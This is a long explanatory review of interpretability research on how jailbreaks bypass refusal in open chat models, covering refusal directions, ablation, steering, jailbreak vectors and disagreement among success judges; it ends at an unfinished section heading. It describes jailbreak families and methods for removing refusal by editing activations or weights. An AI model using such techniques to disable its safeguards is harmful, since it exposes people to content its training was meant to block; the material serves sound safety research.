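# How jailbreaks bypass refusal inside language models: evidence from representations and circuits

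## What happens inside a chat model between a prompt and a refusal?

A chat model is a language model trained to answer users' requests and to refuse some of them, such as requests for help with a crime. A jailbreak is a change to the prompt that makes the model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Users have shared jailbreaks for ChatGPT on social media since its first release, and researchers have collected dozens of kinds. Much of this research only compares prompts with replies. But anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen. Researchers can then record the numbers the model computes as it produces a reply, or change those numbers while it runs. Studies that do this try to explain why rewording a request changes how the model processes it.

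### From the prompt to the first word of the reply

*Jailbroken* (2023), by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, includes the mild example "What tools do I need to cut down a stop sign?" Software first splits this request into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Each layer of the model then adds to these vectors. Interpretability researchers call a token's running vector its residual stream, and the vector's value at a given layer an activation.

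Each layer makes two additions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, give them in a form that leaves out details such as normalisation. With x for the residual stream of the token at position i, they come to this:

- x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attention(x₁, …, xᵢ)
- next layer's xᵢ = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

Attention is the only step that moves information between tokens. Many attention heads work in parallel, and each computes how much information to take from every token up to the current one. The vector at "sign" can therefore take in information from "cut down", but not the other way around. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small neural network that processes each token's vector separately.

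Chat software wraps the user's text in a template before passing it to the model. The template includes fixed tokens that mark the end of the user's message and the start of the model's reply. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final template token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software uses those probabilities to pick the first token of the reply, appends it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next one. If "I'm sorry" is a likely opening, the model will probably refuse.

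Many studies read the activation at the last token before the reply because it is the only position with access to the whole prompt, and the model predicts the first word of the reply directly from it. This token is also the same whatever the user typed. In the template shown in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2024), for example, it is always a colon, so any difference in its activation between two prompts must come from earlier in the text.

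The template tokens that follow the user's message help produce refusals. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) removed these tokens from plainly harmful requests to three models. Refusals fell from 100% to 85.3% for Llama 2 Chat 7B, from 98% to 81.3% for Qwen2 Instruct 7B, and from 96% to 58.9% for Llama 3 Instruct 8B. In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) also report that safety decisions across a range of models rely heavily on information the model gathers in the template region.

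But the models still refused most requests without those tokens, so some of what drives refusal must come before them. Studies differ in the token at which they read the model's internal representations. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, used the last token of the user's instruction. Zhao and colleagues used both that token and the last template token, and got different results from the two.

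There is also reason to measure activations during the reply, not just at the end of the prompt. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, compared activations from conversations with harmful and benign replies in Llama 3.1 8B. The two groups overlapped right after the prompt but separated as the reply went on, provided the researchers re-inserted the template tokens that open a reply and read the activations there. The overlap appears in a two-dimensional projection of the activations, so a detector that uses all the dimensions might distinguish the groups better.

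### The main families of jailbreak

Researchers group jailbreaks by what they do to the request. Six families come up again and again:

- Role-play prompts cast the model as a character, or present the request as part of a story.
- Style instructions restrict the form or wording of the reply in ways that fit badly with a refusal.
- Obfuscation encodes the request, misspells it or splits it up.
- Translation puts it into another language, often one with little training data.
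- Adversarial suffixes are strings, usually unreadable, that a search algorithm finds and attaches to the request; most mechanistic studies use the algorithm GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient).
- Multi-turn attacks spread the request over several messages.

The families overlap, and the most effective prompts that Wei and colleagues tested in 2023 combined several simple techniques. Ball and colleagues took most of their 26 jailbreak types from Wei and colleagues' collection, but left out some encodings and all multi-turn jailbreaks.

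### Two hypotheses from outside the model

Wei and colleagues also proposed the explanation that internal studies most often start from. It has two parts.

Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe. The idea of competing objectives is that a prompt can make the first two goals conflict with the third. For example, a prompt may tell the model to begin its reply cheerfully. This instruction is harmless in itself, so the model follows it. A refusal would be an unlikely continuation of that opening, so the model goes on to answer the request.

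Mismatched generalisation occurs when safety training covers a much narrower range of text than pretraining. A model may learn an encoding or a rare language in pretraining, while its safety training includes no harmful requests in that form. It then answers such requests competently instead of refusing them.

To test the account, Wei and colleagues changed one part of a jailbreak at a time. On GPT-4, an attack that dictated the opening of the reply worked on seven of 32 harmful requests (22%), compared with two (6%) when the dictated opening was a neutral greeting. Instructions that ruled out the usual wording of refusals worked on 25% of requests, while the inverted instructions worked on none. The comparison between openings is thin evidence because it rests on so few successes, and neither opening worked on Claude v1.3.

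GPT-4 answered 34% of the harmful requests when they were written in a common text encoding. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3%, and most of its other replies were neither refusals nor relevant answers, apparently because it could not read the encoding. Mismatched generalisation would predict this difference, since a disguise can work only on a model that is able to understand it.

All of this evidence is behavioural. Wei and colleagues had no access to the parameters of GPT-4 or Claude, described their confirmation as indirect, and left open whether anyone could interpret the results of safety training mechanistically. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the two explanations a prominent hypothesis and said the reasons for the failures were insufficiently understood.

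The two ideas suggest different patterns in the model's activations. If objectives compete, the activations should still show some sign that the request is harmful, but something else outweighs it. That sign should be faint or missing if safety training didn't cover the disguised form of the request. A single prompt could work partly in both ways.

### Directions, projections and cosines

Researchers usually look for such a sign with a method called difference-in-means. They average the model's activations at one layer and one token position over a set of harmful requests, do the same for harmless requests, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. Arditi and colleagues used 128 requests of each kind. The resulting vector points from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one, and researchers can use its direction as a scale on which to place any other prompt.

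Real activations have thousands of components, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the mean activation is (4, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 0), and scaling it to length one gives the direction (1, 0). Suppose also that a jailbroken version of a harmful request has the activation (1.5, 2).

There are two common ways to measure where an activation lies relative to the direction. The projection is how far the activation extends along the direction, which here is its first component. Cosine similarity is the projection divided by the activation's length, so it depends only on the angle between the activation and the direction.

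| Activation | Projection | Length | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful mean (4, 1) | 4 | 4.12 | 0.97 |
| Harmless mean (1, 1) | 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Jailbroken prompt (1.5, 2) | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.60 |

The jailbroken prompt's projection onto the harm direction is slightly higher than the harmless mean, but its cosine similarity to that direction is lower than a harmless request's. This is because the jailbreak adds a lot to the second component, which is unrelated to harm in this example, and the longer vector has a lower cosine.

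Both the cosine and the projection are valid measures. Models rescale activations before most of their computations, which is a reason to compare angles, as cosines do. The projection of a sum is the sum of the projections, so a researcher can split the total among the attention heads and MLPs that contributed to it. Arditi and colleagues use cosines for whole activations and projections for the output of single heads. Ball and colleagues mostly report cosines. Zhao and colleagues take the cosine with the harmful mean and subtract the cosine with the harmless mean. For the prompt in the table, that is about 0.78 minus 0.99, which puts it in the harmless group. The choice of measure may therefore partly explain why a plot shows a jailbreak pushing "harmfulness" below the harmless level.

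### What counts as an explanation

Evidence about jailbreaks comes in three grades, and claims in this field often run ahead of the grade they rest on.

The weakest kind of evidence is a pattern that accompanies jailbreaks. Examples are the cosine plots and results from probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property off activations. Zhang and colleagues trained a linear probe on the re-inserted template tokens, and it told harmful replies from benign ones with more than 99.5% accuracy across several model families. This shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it to decide whether to refuse.

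An intervention that changes the outcome is stronger evidence. In steering, a researcher adds or subtracts a vector from the activations while the model runs. In the example, adding (3, 0) to the harmless mean, (1, 1), gives the harmful mean, (4, 1). Directional ablation removes the part of each activation that lies along a given direction. Ablating the direction of (3, 0) turns both means into (0, 1), so they no longer differ. Arditi and colleagues used both methods to show that one direction can switch refusal on and off.

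Interventions need controls, because a large enough push in any direction may disrupt a model. So Ball and colleagues compared their steering vectors with a random vector of the same length. Even with controls, showing that a direction can stop a refusal doesn't show that a given jailbreak stops it that way.

To connect a prompt to a refusal, researchers can try to trace the effect of the prompt's words through particular components to the first token of the reply. Much of this tracing uses two methods, activation patching and attention knockout. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on a refused prompt and a jailbroken one, then copies an activation from one run into the other. If copying a single activation from the refused run into the jailbroken run restores the refusal, that activation carried at least part of the signal for refusal. Attention knockout blocks attention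 between chosen groups of tokens, such as from the final template tokens back to the harmful request. If the refusal then disappears, the model needed that route to refuse. Both methods put the model into states that no ordinary prompt may produce, so a surprising result can be an artefact of the intervention.

### Deciding whether a jailbreak worked

All these methods depend on sorting prompts by whether they bypassed refusal. The standard summary is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a jailbreak gets the model to answer. A person or a program has to judge each reply, and the choice of judge can greatly change the result.

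Wei and colleagues read the replies themselves and labeled each one as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear. A faster method is to have a program search for stock refusal phrases and count every other reply as a successful attack. Such a program can't distinguish an answer from gibberish, and small details of its design can change the result. If a reply gives the instructions and then closes with an apology, a program that checks only the opening words counts it as a successful attack. A program that searches the whole text, as Arditi and colleagues' did, counts it as a refusal, which is why they also used Llama Guard 2, a classifier model from Meta, to check whether the content was harmful.

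*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), by Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, shows how far judges can disagree about whether a jailbreak succeeded. The researchers ran eight attacks on three small open models, with 50 requests each. Translation into low-resource languages succeeded 96.0% of the time by phrase matching, 62.7% according to a trained classifier, and 2.7% when a language model scored the replies against a written rubric. The researchers read 50 replies from one of the models, Vicuna, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The classifier sometimes gave a lower success rate than the rubric. For GCG on Llama 2, phrase matching gave 34%, the classifier 4% and the rubric 18%, and for one role-play attack the classifier found no successes where the rubric gave 37.3%. Nobody had checked the rubric judge against human labels in this setting, so its 2.7% can't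 be treated as the true rate.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels on two sets of replies. The best judge, which breaks a request into sub-questions and scores each one, wrongly labelled 5.8% of failed attacks as successes in one set and 3.9% in the other. The prompted judge from JailbreakBench, a popular benchmark, did much worse on the set without outright refusals, where human labellers agreed with only 64.7% of its "success" labels. Its accuracy there was 85.5%, but 257 of the 330 replies were failures, so a judge that always answered "failed" would have scored 78%. Both sets are in English, and each came from a team that had also built one of the judges.

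Empty successes, where the model complies but its reply is of little use, may be caused by changes inside the model as well as by the judge. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports that jailbreaks that get past safety training tend to reduce a model's capabilities.

Counting a misunderstood request as a successful jailbreak inflates the success rate and can also mislead studies of a model's internals. If a model mistakes a harmful request for a translation exercise, its activations may well look harmless. A researcher who counts the reply as a successful jailbreak could then wrongly conclude that the attack suppressed the model's harm signals. Ball and colleagues had a similar problem. Their two automated judges gave one attack on Qwen1.5 14B a success rate of 85.5%, but when they read the replies, they found that the model often just repeated the question,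 so they dropped the attack from their analysis of that model.

Repeated attempts also raise the chance of getting past a refusal. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, so a 1% chance becomes roughly 60% after 90 tries. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 the same 50 harmful requests 100 times each, without a jailbreak and with an ordinary amount of randomness in word choice. Half of the requests got at least one reply that the rubric judge counted as harmful, though an informal check by hand found 42%. Each prompt was identical across its 100 runs, so the activations at the end of the prompt were too, and only the random choice of words varied. Those activations can explain how likely a refusal is, but not why one run ended in a refusal and the next did not.

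## Is refusal controlled by a single direction?

The claim that a single direction controls refusal comes from Arditi and colleagues. They tested 13 open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. In each, they found a direction that could turn refusals off and on. Later studies have largely reproduced the effect but disagree about whether it means a model has only one mechanism for refusing.

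### Finding and testing the direction

The researchers computed the difference-in-means between harmful and harmless requests at every layer and at every template token after the user's message, so a model with 32 layers and five such tokens would give 160 candidate vectors. They then tested each candidate on 32 more requests of each kind, looking for the one that best stopped refusals when removed and caused them when added, while otherwise changing the model's behaviour as little as possible.

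To test the chosen direction, the researchers ran each model on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. The unmodified models refused nearly all of them. When the researchers ablated the direction at every layer and token, the models stopped refusing most of the requests and produced harmful content. The researchers also added the vector at a single layer while the models processed 100 harmless requests, and the models began to refuse those too. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B refused and said that yoga can be dangerous.

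Removing the direction left scores on standard tests of general knowledge, science and arithmetic close to the originals in nearly all the models. But scores fell consistently on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

### What "necessary and sufficient" means here

Arditi and colleagues call the direction necessary for refusal because the models mostly stop refusing without it, and sufficient because adding it makes them refuse requests they would otherwise answer. Both claims describe the average effect of an intervention over a set of prompts. Other directions could have the same effects, and other factors could contribute to an ordinary refusal. The researchers also picked the candidate direction that did best on these two tests, so the experiments show that at least one such direction exists. The researchers describe the work as "more of an existence proof" than a careful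 study of how to extract the direction.

The evidence that the direction is necessary for refusal has gaps. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner et al., 2025) repeated the ablation on seven models, six of them new. The attack success rate rose from under 10% in every model to between 53% (Qwen2.5 1.5B) and 80% (Llama 3 8B). A replication in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%. In that study, the activations for harmless requests that the model wrongly refused overlapped with those for requests it answered. This suggests that a model can refuse for reasons that the direction doesn't capture.

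Llama 2 is the clearest exception. Its default system prompt, a block of standing instructions placed before the user's message, contains explicit safety guidelines. Arditi and colleagues permanently edited models' weights in a way equivalent to ablation, then compared attack success rates with and without the system prompt. The rate for Llama 2 7B was 79.9% without the prompt but only 22.6% with it. For the 70B version, it was 62.9% without and 4.4% with. Qwen 7B, whose system prompt is minimal, scored 74.8% without it and 79.2% with it. So Llama 2 can still refuse when it can't represent the direction, as long as other text in the prompt encourages it to. Further analysis suggested that the wording of the system prompts didn't fully explain the difference between the Llama 2 and Qwen families.

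It is also unclear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues named the "refusal direction" for its effect, and say it could represent "harm" or "danger", or nothing people would easily recognise. Their method can't distinguish these possibilities, because the harmful requests were also the ones the models refused. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) instead subtracts the average for answered prompts from the average for refused prompts, which ties the vector more closely to refusal. Zhao and colleagues argued that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions.

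### Measuring refusal from a non-zero baseline

Ablation sets an activation's projection onto the direction to zero. This assumes that zero means "no refusal", which Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) point out in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* is not guaranteed. In the earlier two-component example, the harmful mean was (4, 1) and the harmless mean was (1, 1). Ablation changed even the harmless mean's projection from 1 to 0, perhaps moving it to a region that the model never encounters.

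An affine function is a linear function plus a constant. In the affine account, the constant makes the harmless mean the zero point. If p is an activation's projection, the degree of refusal is

α = (p − harmless mean's p) / (harmful mean's p − harmless mean's p)

In the example, this is (p − 1)/3, which is 0 at the harmless mean and 1 at the harmful mean. The jailbroken prompt has a projection of 1.5, so its value is about 0.17.

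Marshall and colleagues use this scale in affine concept editing, a method that replaces a prompt's α with a value the researcher chooses. Setting α to 0 gives both means a projection of 1, and setting it to 1 gives both a projection of 4. Adding the vector (3, 0) is less exact because the result depends on the prompt's starting projection. It raises the harmless mean's projection from 1 to 4 but the harmful mean's from 4 to 7.

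They tested the method on ten models, including Llama 3 70B, and found that it controlled refusal more consistently than adding the vector. The biggest difference was in Hermes Eagle, a recurrent network from the RWKV family whose architecture differs from that of the other chat models discussed here. Ordinary ablation made it produce nonsense, while the affine edit gave coherent answers. But the control was imperfect. In Llama 3 8B, harmful and harmless requests led to nearly the same refusal rate only when the researchers overshot the two means, with α at −0.5 or 1.5. They suggest that the vector may be flawed, or that a linear edit can't fully erase refusal.

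The affine account keeps the single direction and corrects the scale along it, so it is a refinement of Arditi and colleagues' claim.

### Refusal cones and independent directions

Wollschläger and colleagues pose a more fundamental challenge. They used gradient-based optimisation, rather than averaged activations, to find vectors that behave like a refusal direction. Adding such a vector should make refusal more likely, and ablating it should stop refusals of harmful requests while leaving replies to harmless ones unchanged. Ablating the vectors they found stopped refusals about as well as ablating the difference-in-means vector, and did 40% less damage to TruthfulQA scores on average. This suggests that the difference-in-means vector includes something besides refusal.

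They then looked for whole regions of such vectors, which they call refusal cones. A cone starts from several basis vectors at right angles to each other, b₁ to b_N, and contains every mixture of the form

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N

in which no λ is negative and at least one is positive. To qualify as a refusal cone, the mixtures must control refusal too, and not only the basis vectors. The researchers sampled 256 directions from each cone and found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. The weakest directions became less effective as the number of dimensions grew. Larger Qwen2.5 models supported larger cones, possibly because their activations have more components (5,120 in the 14B model, against 1,536 in the 1.5B model).

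A cone contains infinitely many refusal directions, but they could all act on one mechanism. If two directions are orthogonal, ablating one doesn't immediately change the projection onto the other, but later layers can still compute one from the other. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference-in-means direction also weakened the difference-in-means direction in later layers, and ablating the difference-in-means direction weakened the orthogonal one.

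They therefore proposed a stricter test, under which two directions are representationally independent if ablating either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity to the other unchanged at every layer. They found several directions that approximately met this condition and whose removal stopped refusals far more often than removing a random vector did. Each new direction tended to be less effective than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, the attack success rate rose with each direction added to the ablated set, and ablating four or more worked better than difference-in-means. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not produce a similar gain.

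That additive effect is the strongest evidence that refusal involves more than one mechanism, though it comes from one small model. The researchers also trained all their directions towards the same target replies, which they generated using the difference-in-means direction. They acknowledge that the shared targets may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

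These experiments all concern harmful requests, but models also decline for other reasons. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 sets of prompts that call for some kind of refusal in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. Some involve hate speech, crime or professional advice. Others leave out necessary information, have no definite answer, ask for something the model can't do, or treat the model as a person. For each set, they computed a difference-in-means direction in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B Chat, using 32 prompts that call for refusal and 32 benign ones.

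They report the full set of cosines only for Gemma. The directions for hate speech and crime were nearly the same, with a cosine of 0.92. At the other extreme, the directions for incomplete requests and for XSTest, a benchmark for excessive refusal, had a cosine of −0.06. Sampling error can't explain differences this large, because directions computed from different samples of the same kind of prompt had average cosines above 0.95. The −0.06 may be partly an artefact, since XSTest has its own benign prompts while the other ten sets share theirs. Without XSTest, the lowest cosine is 0.13, between incomplete requests and a general set of harmful ones.

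Despite these differences, adding any of the 11 vectors had a similar effect on Gemma. At the strongest setting, the model refused at least 92% of the prompts it should refuse and at least 93% of the benign ones. Joad and colleagues conclude that all the directions act as one control for refusal, with the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing benign ones. But directions will look alike when the model refuses almost everything. In Qwen, the direction for incomplete requests did not have this effect and left the refusal rate at 50%, the same as without steering.

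The directions differed more in the reasons the model gave for refusing. When the researchers induced refusals in Gemma with the direction for requests that treat it as a person, it always cited its own limitations. With the direction for incomplete requests, it called the request unclear in 76% of its refusals. The pattern was weaker in Llama, where nine of the 11 directions mostly produced refusals on safety grounds.

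Ablation separated the kinds of refusal more clearly. After the researchers removed a direction derived from safety prompts, Gemma stopped refusing the test requests about hate speech, crime and inappropriate topics. It still refused 34% to 45% of each of four other kinds of request: those that were incomplete, indeterminate, beyond its abilities or addressed to it as a person. After ablation, Llama refused 11% to 49% of these four kinds and Qwen refused 15% to 47%. However, the researchers had chosen all the prompts because Gemma refused them, so the figures for Llama and Qwen don't show how much ablation changed those models' refusal rates.

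The choice of direction also mattered much more for removing refusals than for causing them. Each of the 11 directions could make Gemma refuse, but ablating any one of them stopped at most 14.1% of its refusals in a test across all the categories. Ablating a direction from a different, curated set of 32 harmful prompts stopped 75.8%. Many directions may therefore be sufficient for refusal while few are necessary, which helps explain why Arditi and colleagues had to test their candidates for both properties.

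Joad and colleagues argue that the 11 kinds of refusal share a common core. In their main results, a direction built from an even mixture of all 11 stops between 69.5% and 87.1% of refusals, depending on the model. But their appendix lists the same figures under directions built from other selections of prompts, and gives averages of only 27% to 46% for the even mixtures. They also used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features. In each of three Gemma layers, almost 900 of the 1,000 features most associated with refusal were the same for all 11 kinds. This overlap is better evidence for a common core, although lists that long may include many features that hardly distinguish refused prompts from answered ones.

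### Can one direction control what several directions represent?

A made-up example shows how both sets of findings could be true. Suppose a model adds up three signals, A, B and C, and refuses when the total is above 2.5.

| Case | A | B | C | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | Refuses |
| Harmless request | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Answers |
| Harmful request, A removed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Answers |
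| Harmless request, 3 added to A | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | Refuses |
| Harmful request, A removed, system prompt raises B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Refuses |
| Harmful request, jailbreak removes B and C | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Answers |

An experimenter who tested only A would find it both necessary and sufficient for refusal on these requests. B and C also contribute, though, and with a strict enough system prompt they produce a refusal without A, much as Llama 2 still refused after the weight edit. Real models don't necessarily add signals this way, but the example shows that experiments on one direction can establish that it controls refusal without ruling out that others are involved.

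The independent directions in Gemma 2 2B and the refusals that survived ablation are both evidence against the stronger claim that refusal is only a single direction.

Training may explain why one direction has so much control over refusal. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) linked the concentration of refusal in a few dimensions of OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, to training examples that repeatedly open with the same words. Controlled fine-tuning experiments gave evidence that more varied openings can spread refusal over more dimensions and make it harder to ablate. If this holds for larger models, how strongly a single direction controls refusal may depend on how developers write their refusal examples.

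### What each account predicts about jailbreaks

If refusal depends on one direction, a successful jailbreak has to lower the activation's projection onto it or stop later layers from responding to it. Restoring the projection should restore the refusal, whatever jailbreak was used. Arditi and colleagues found that one adversarial suffix suppressed the direction in Qwen 1.8B.

On the affine account, a jailbreak only has to bring the projection close to the level of harmless requests, rather than all the way to zero. A jailbreak that lowers the projection by a fixed amount should therefore work on mildly harmful requests whose projection is already near that level, and fail on requests that start much higher.

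If several independent directions control refusal, different jailbreaks could suppress different ones. Some would then succeed while the projection onto the difference-in-means direction stayed high, like the jailbreak in the last row of the table, and a detector that monitored only that direction would miss them. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that a prompt can affect one of their independent directions. Suffixes they optimised partly to suppress it bypassed refusal 36% of the time, about as often as ablating it did. Ordinary jailbreaks aren't optimised for this, so they may not suppress that direction.

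The study of 11 refusal types suggests that a jailbreak could suppress refusals on safety grounds and leave the others in place. The model might then still decline a harmful request, but because the prompt is confusing or asks for something it can't do. A judge that counts every refusal as a failed attack would underestimate how often the jailbreak overcame the model's safety training.

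## Do different jailbreaks shift activations in the same way?

If all jailbreaks bypass refusal through the same mechanism, they should change a model's activations in similar ways, and undoing one jailbreak's change should stop the others from working. Ball and colleagues tested both predictions and found support for each. But the features that distinguish successful jailbreaks from failed ones seem to vary much more between attacks.

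### Building a jailbreak vector

A jailbreak vector is a difference-in-means, like the refusal direction, but Ball and colleagues computed it by comparing each harmful request with a jailbroken version of the same request. For example, they paired the question about cutting down a stop sign with a prompt that asks for a Wikipedia article on that question. For each type of jailbreak they computed

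v = average of (activation with the jailbreak − activation without it)

over 282 pairs, reading both activations at the last token of the instruction. Because the request is the same in both prompts, its topic largely cancels out. What remains is the average effect of the jailbreak's wording.

They started from 352 harmful requests and 26 jailbreak types, and set aside 70 of the requests for testing. They took the vectors from a middle layer (layer 14, 16 or 20, depending on the model's size), where earlier work had found steering most effective.

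The main analysis covers four models that are easy to jailbreak: Vicuna 7B, Vicuna 13B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B. For each model, the researchers kept the 12 to 14 jailbreak types that worked well enough to study, but these still varied a lot in effectiveness. For example, hiding a request among several poetry tasks worked on only 30% of requests to Qwen, so most of the pairs used to compute that vector probably contained failed jailbreaks. A jailbreak vector therefore describes how a type of prompt changes activations on average, whether or not the model complies.

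### How similar are the vectors?

In their 2024 preprint, Ball and colleagues first plotted the individual differences in two dimensions, before averaging them. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The points clustered by jailbreak type, even for GCG, whose suffixes were different for every request. In the two Vicuna models, types with similar wording also lay near each other, with style restrictions in one group, evil personas in another and fictional framings in a third. Qwen and MPT showed less of this grouping.

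The clusters show that the model's activations reflect a prompt's wording, which is unsurprising. As the preprint points out, jailbreaks with very different wording could still trigger similar pathways in the model.

The averaged vectors are more similar than the clusters might suggest. Every pair had a positive cosine similarity, with means between 0.49 and 0.66 across models. Two random vectors with thousands of components would have a cosine similarity close to zero.

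To see what these numbers could mean, suppose each jailbreak vector is the sum of a part s that all types share and a part u that is unique to its type. If all the vectors have the same length, and the unique parts are at right angles to s and to each other, the cosine between any two vectors is

|s|² / (|s|² + |u|²)

The reported means would then put roughly half to two-thirds of each vector's squared length in the shared part. Real jailbreak vectors don't divide this cleanly, because related types also share components that the others lack. But the calculation shows that two vectors with a cosine of 0.5 can each have a large shared component and an equally large specific one.

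The cosine similarity could also be high because transformer activations tend to lie in a narrow cone, which makes even unrelated vectors look alike. Ball and colleagues checked for this with two control vectors. They made one by translating the harmful requests into Italian, which rarely works as a jailbreak on most of these models, and the other from 203 pairs of happy and sad statements. The Italian vector was less similar to the jailbreak vectors than they were to each other, and the happiness vector was even less similar. The gap was smallest in MPT, where the Italian requests bypassed refusal 22% of the time.

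These controls make it unlikely that crowding explains all of the similarity. But the vectors could still be similar because most of the jailbreaks lengthen the prompt and add instructions, which translation doesn't do. A better control would be a prompt that adds instructions but fails as a jailbreak. The researchers' collection contained one, the inverted refusal rules from Wei and colleagues, which succeeded less than 5% of the time on each of the four models. The researchers did not report how similar its vector was to the others.

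### Does undoing one jailbreak stop the others?

Similar vectors may not have similar effects, so Ball and colleagues also tested what happens when each vector is subtracted from the model's activations. For each jailbreak type, they took 20 successful prompts that they hadn't used to build that type's vector. They scaled all the jailbreak vectors and a random control vector to the same length, then subtracted each in turn at every token of the prompt and reply. They used Llama Guard and a manual check to judge whether each reply was still harmful.

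Every prompt in the test had worked before the intervention, so the starting success rate was 100%. The table gives the range of success rates afterwards, each averaged over all the jailbreak types tested on that model.

| Model | Jailbreak vectors tested | Success after subtracting a jailbreak vector | Success after subtracting a random vector | Test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 13 | 0–13.1% | 66.2% | 260 |
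| Vicuna 7B | 13 | 0–13.9% | 56.5% | 260 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 12 | 0–0.8% | 61.3% | 240 |
| MPT 7B | 14 | 0–10.7% | 71.4% | 280 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2 | 0% | 80.3% | 37 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 0–5.0% | 85.3% | 37 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 | 8.9–17.8% | 57.2% | 50 |

The most striking results came from the GCG vectors, which the researchers built for both Vicuna models and Qwen. In all three models, the vector stopped every jailbreak tested, including personas and style restrictions, which look nothing like GCG's strings of gibberish. Vectors built from jailbreaks that fit one of Wei and colleagues' two explanations also stopped jailbreaks that fit the other. In Vicuna 13B, for example, the vector for instructions that rule out refusal phrases (competing objectives) stopped jailbreaks that split the request into fragments (mismatched generalisation).

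Some pairings worked less well than the average. In MPT, the vector for one of the Wikipedia prompts left 55% of the jailbreaks that restrict punctuation and word length still working. In Vicuna 7B, the vector for hiding a request among unrelated tasks left 35% of the jailbreaks based on a Machiavellian persona still working. Each pairing was tested on 20 prompts, so 35% is only seven replies, and the result for any single pairing is much less certain than the overall pattern.

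The random vector also had a sizeable effect, but often because it added noise, and some replies no longer addressed the question. In one set of tests on Vicuna 13B, it reduced the success rate to zero because the model output only a line break. Most of the jailbreak vectors instead led to a direct refusal, so the gap between the two columns probably understates the difference between the two kinds of vector.

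Ball and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen with some randomness in word choice, and the results barely changed. The choice of layer mattered more. At layer 4, 63% to 74% of the jailbreaks still worked after the jailbreak vectors were applied, close to the 77% with a random vector. The vectors stopped many more jailbreaks at layers 15 and 25. At layer 40 they also lowered the jailbreaks' success rate, but many of the replies repeated a single token. So whatever the vectors have in common affects refusal mainly from the middle of the network.

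The researchers also ran the experiment in reverse, adding the vectors while the models processed the 70 held-out requests. Vicuna 13B then gave harmful replies to between 34% and 83% of them, depending on the vector, compared with 3% for a random vector. Some vectors had different success rates from the prompts they came from. In Qwen, the poetry vector worked on 84% of requests, compared with 30% for the poetry prompt. In Vicuna 13B, the Machiavellian persona worked on 50% as a vector and 97% as a prompt. These figures come from different numbers of requests, and the vectors had been rescaled, but they suggest that a jailbreak's average shift does not fully explain how the jailbreak works.

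### Llama models and the cost of the intervention

The Llama models appear only in the 2026 version of the study, and the evidence from them is thinner because they resisted most of the jailbreaks. The researchers relied mainly on a newer jailbreak that combines a hypothetical scenario, rules against refusing and a machine-generated suffix, which worked on 78% to 95% of requests. The only other jailbreaks they could use were the prompt that hides a request among unrelated tasks and, for Llama 3.2 3B, the prompt that rules out refusal phrases.

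So the test on Llama 2 and Llama 3 covers transfer between just two types, with 37 prompts in all for each model. In Llama 3.2 3B, one of the three pairings was also between related types, since the combined jailbreak contains rules against refusal phrases. The least effective vector in that model left an average of 17.8% of jailbreaks working. The reported mean and standard deviation imply that these all belonged to one type, in which eight of 15 prompts still succeeded.

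Subtracting a jailbreak vector also made the models less capable. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by up to 2.8 percentage points in the Vicuna models and MPT, up to 5 points in the Llama models and 16 points in Qwen. The vectors stopped nearly every jailbreak in Qwen, but this may be partly because they disrupted the model in ways that went well beyond undoing the jailbreak. Ball and colleagues suggest that tuning the strength and layer of the subtraction would reduce the loss of accuracy. They did not report how often the steered models refused harmless requests, which would have shown whether the vectors undo jailbreaks or simply make refusal more likely.

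All seven models date from 2023 and 2024, and developers have changed their safety training since then.

### Do successful jailbreaks have common features?

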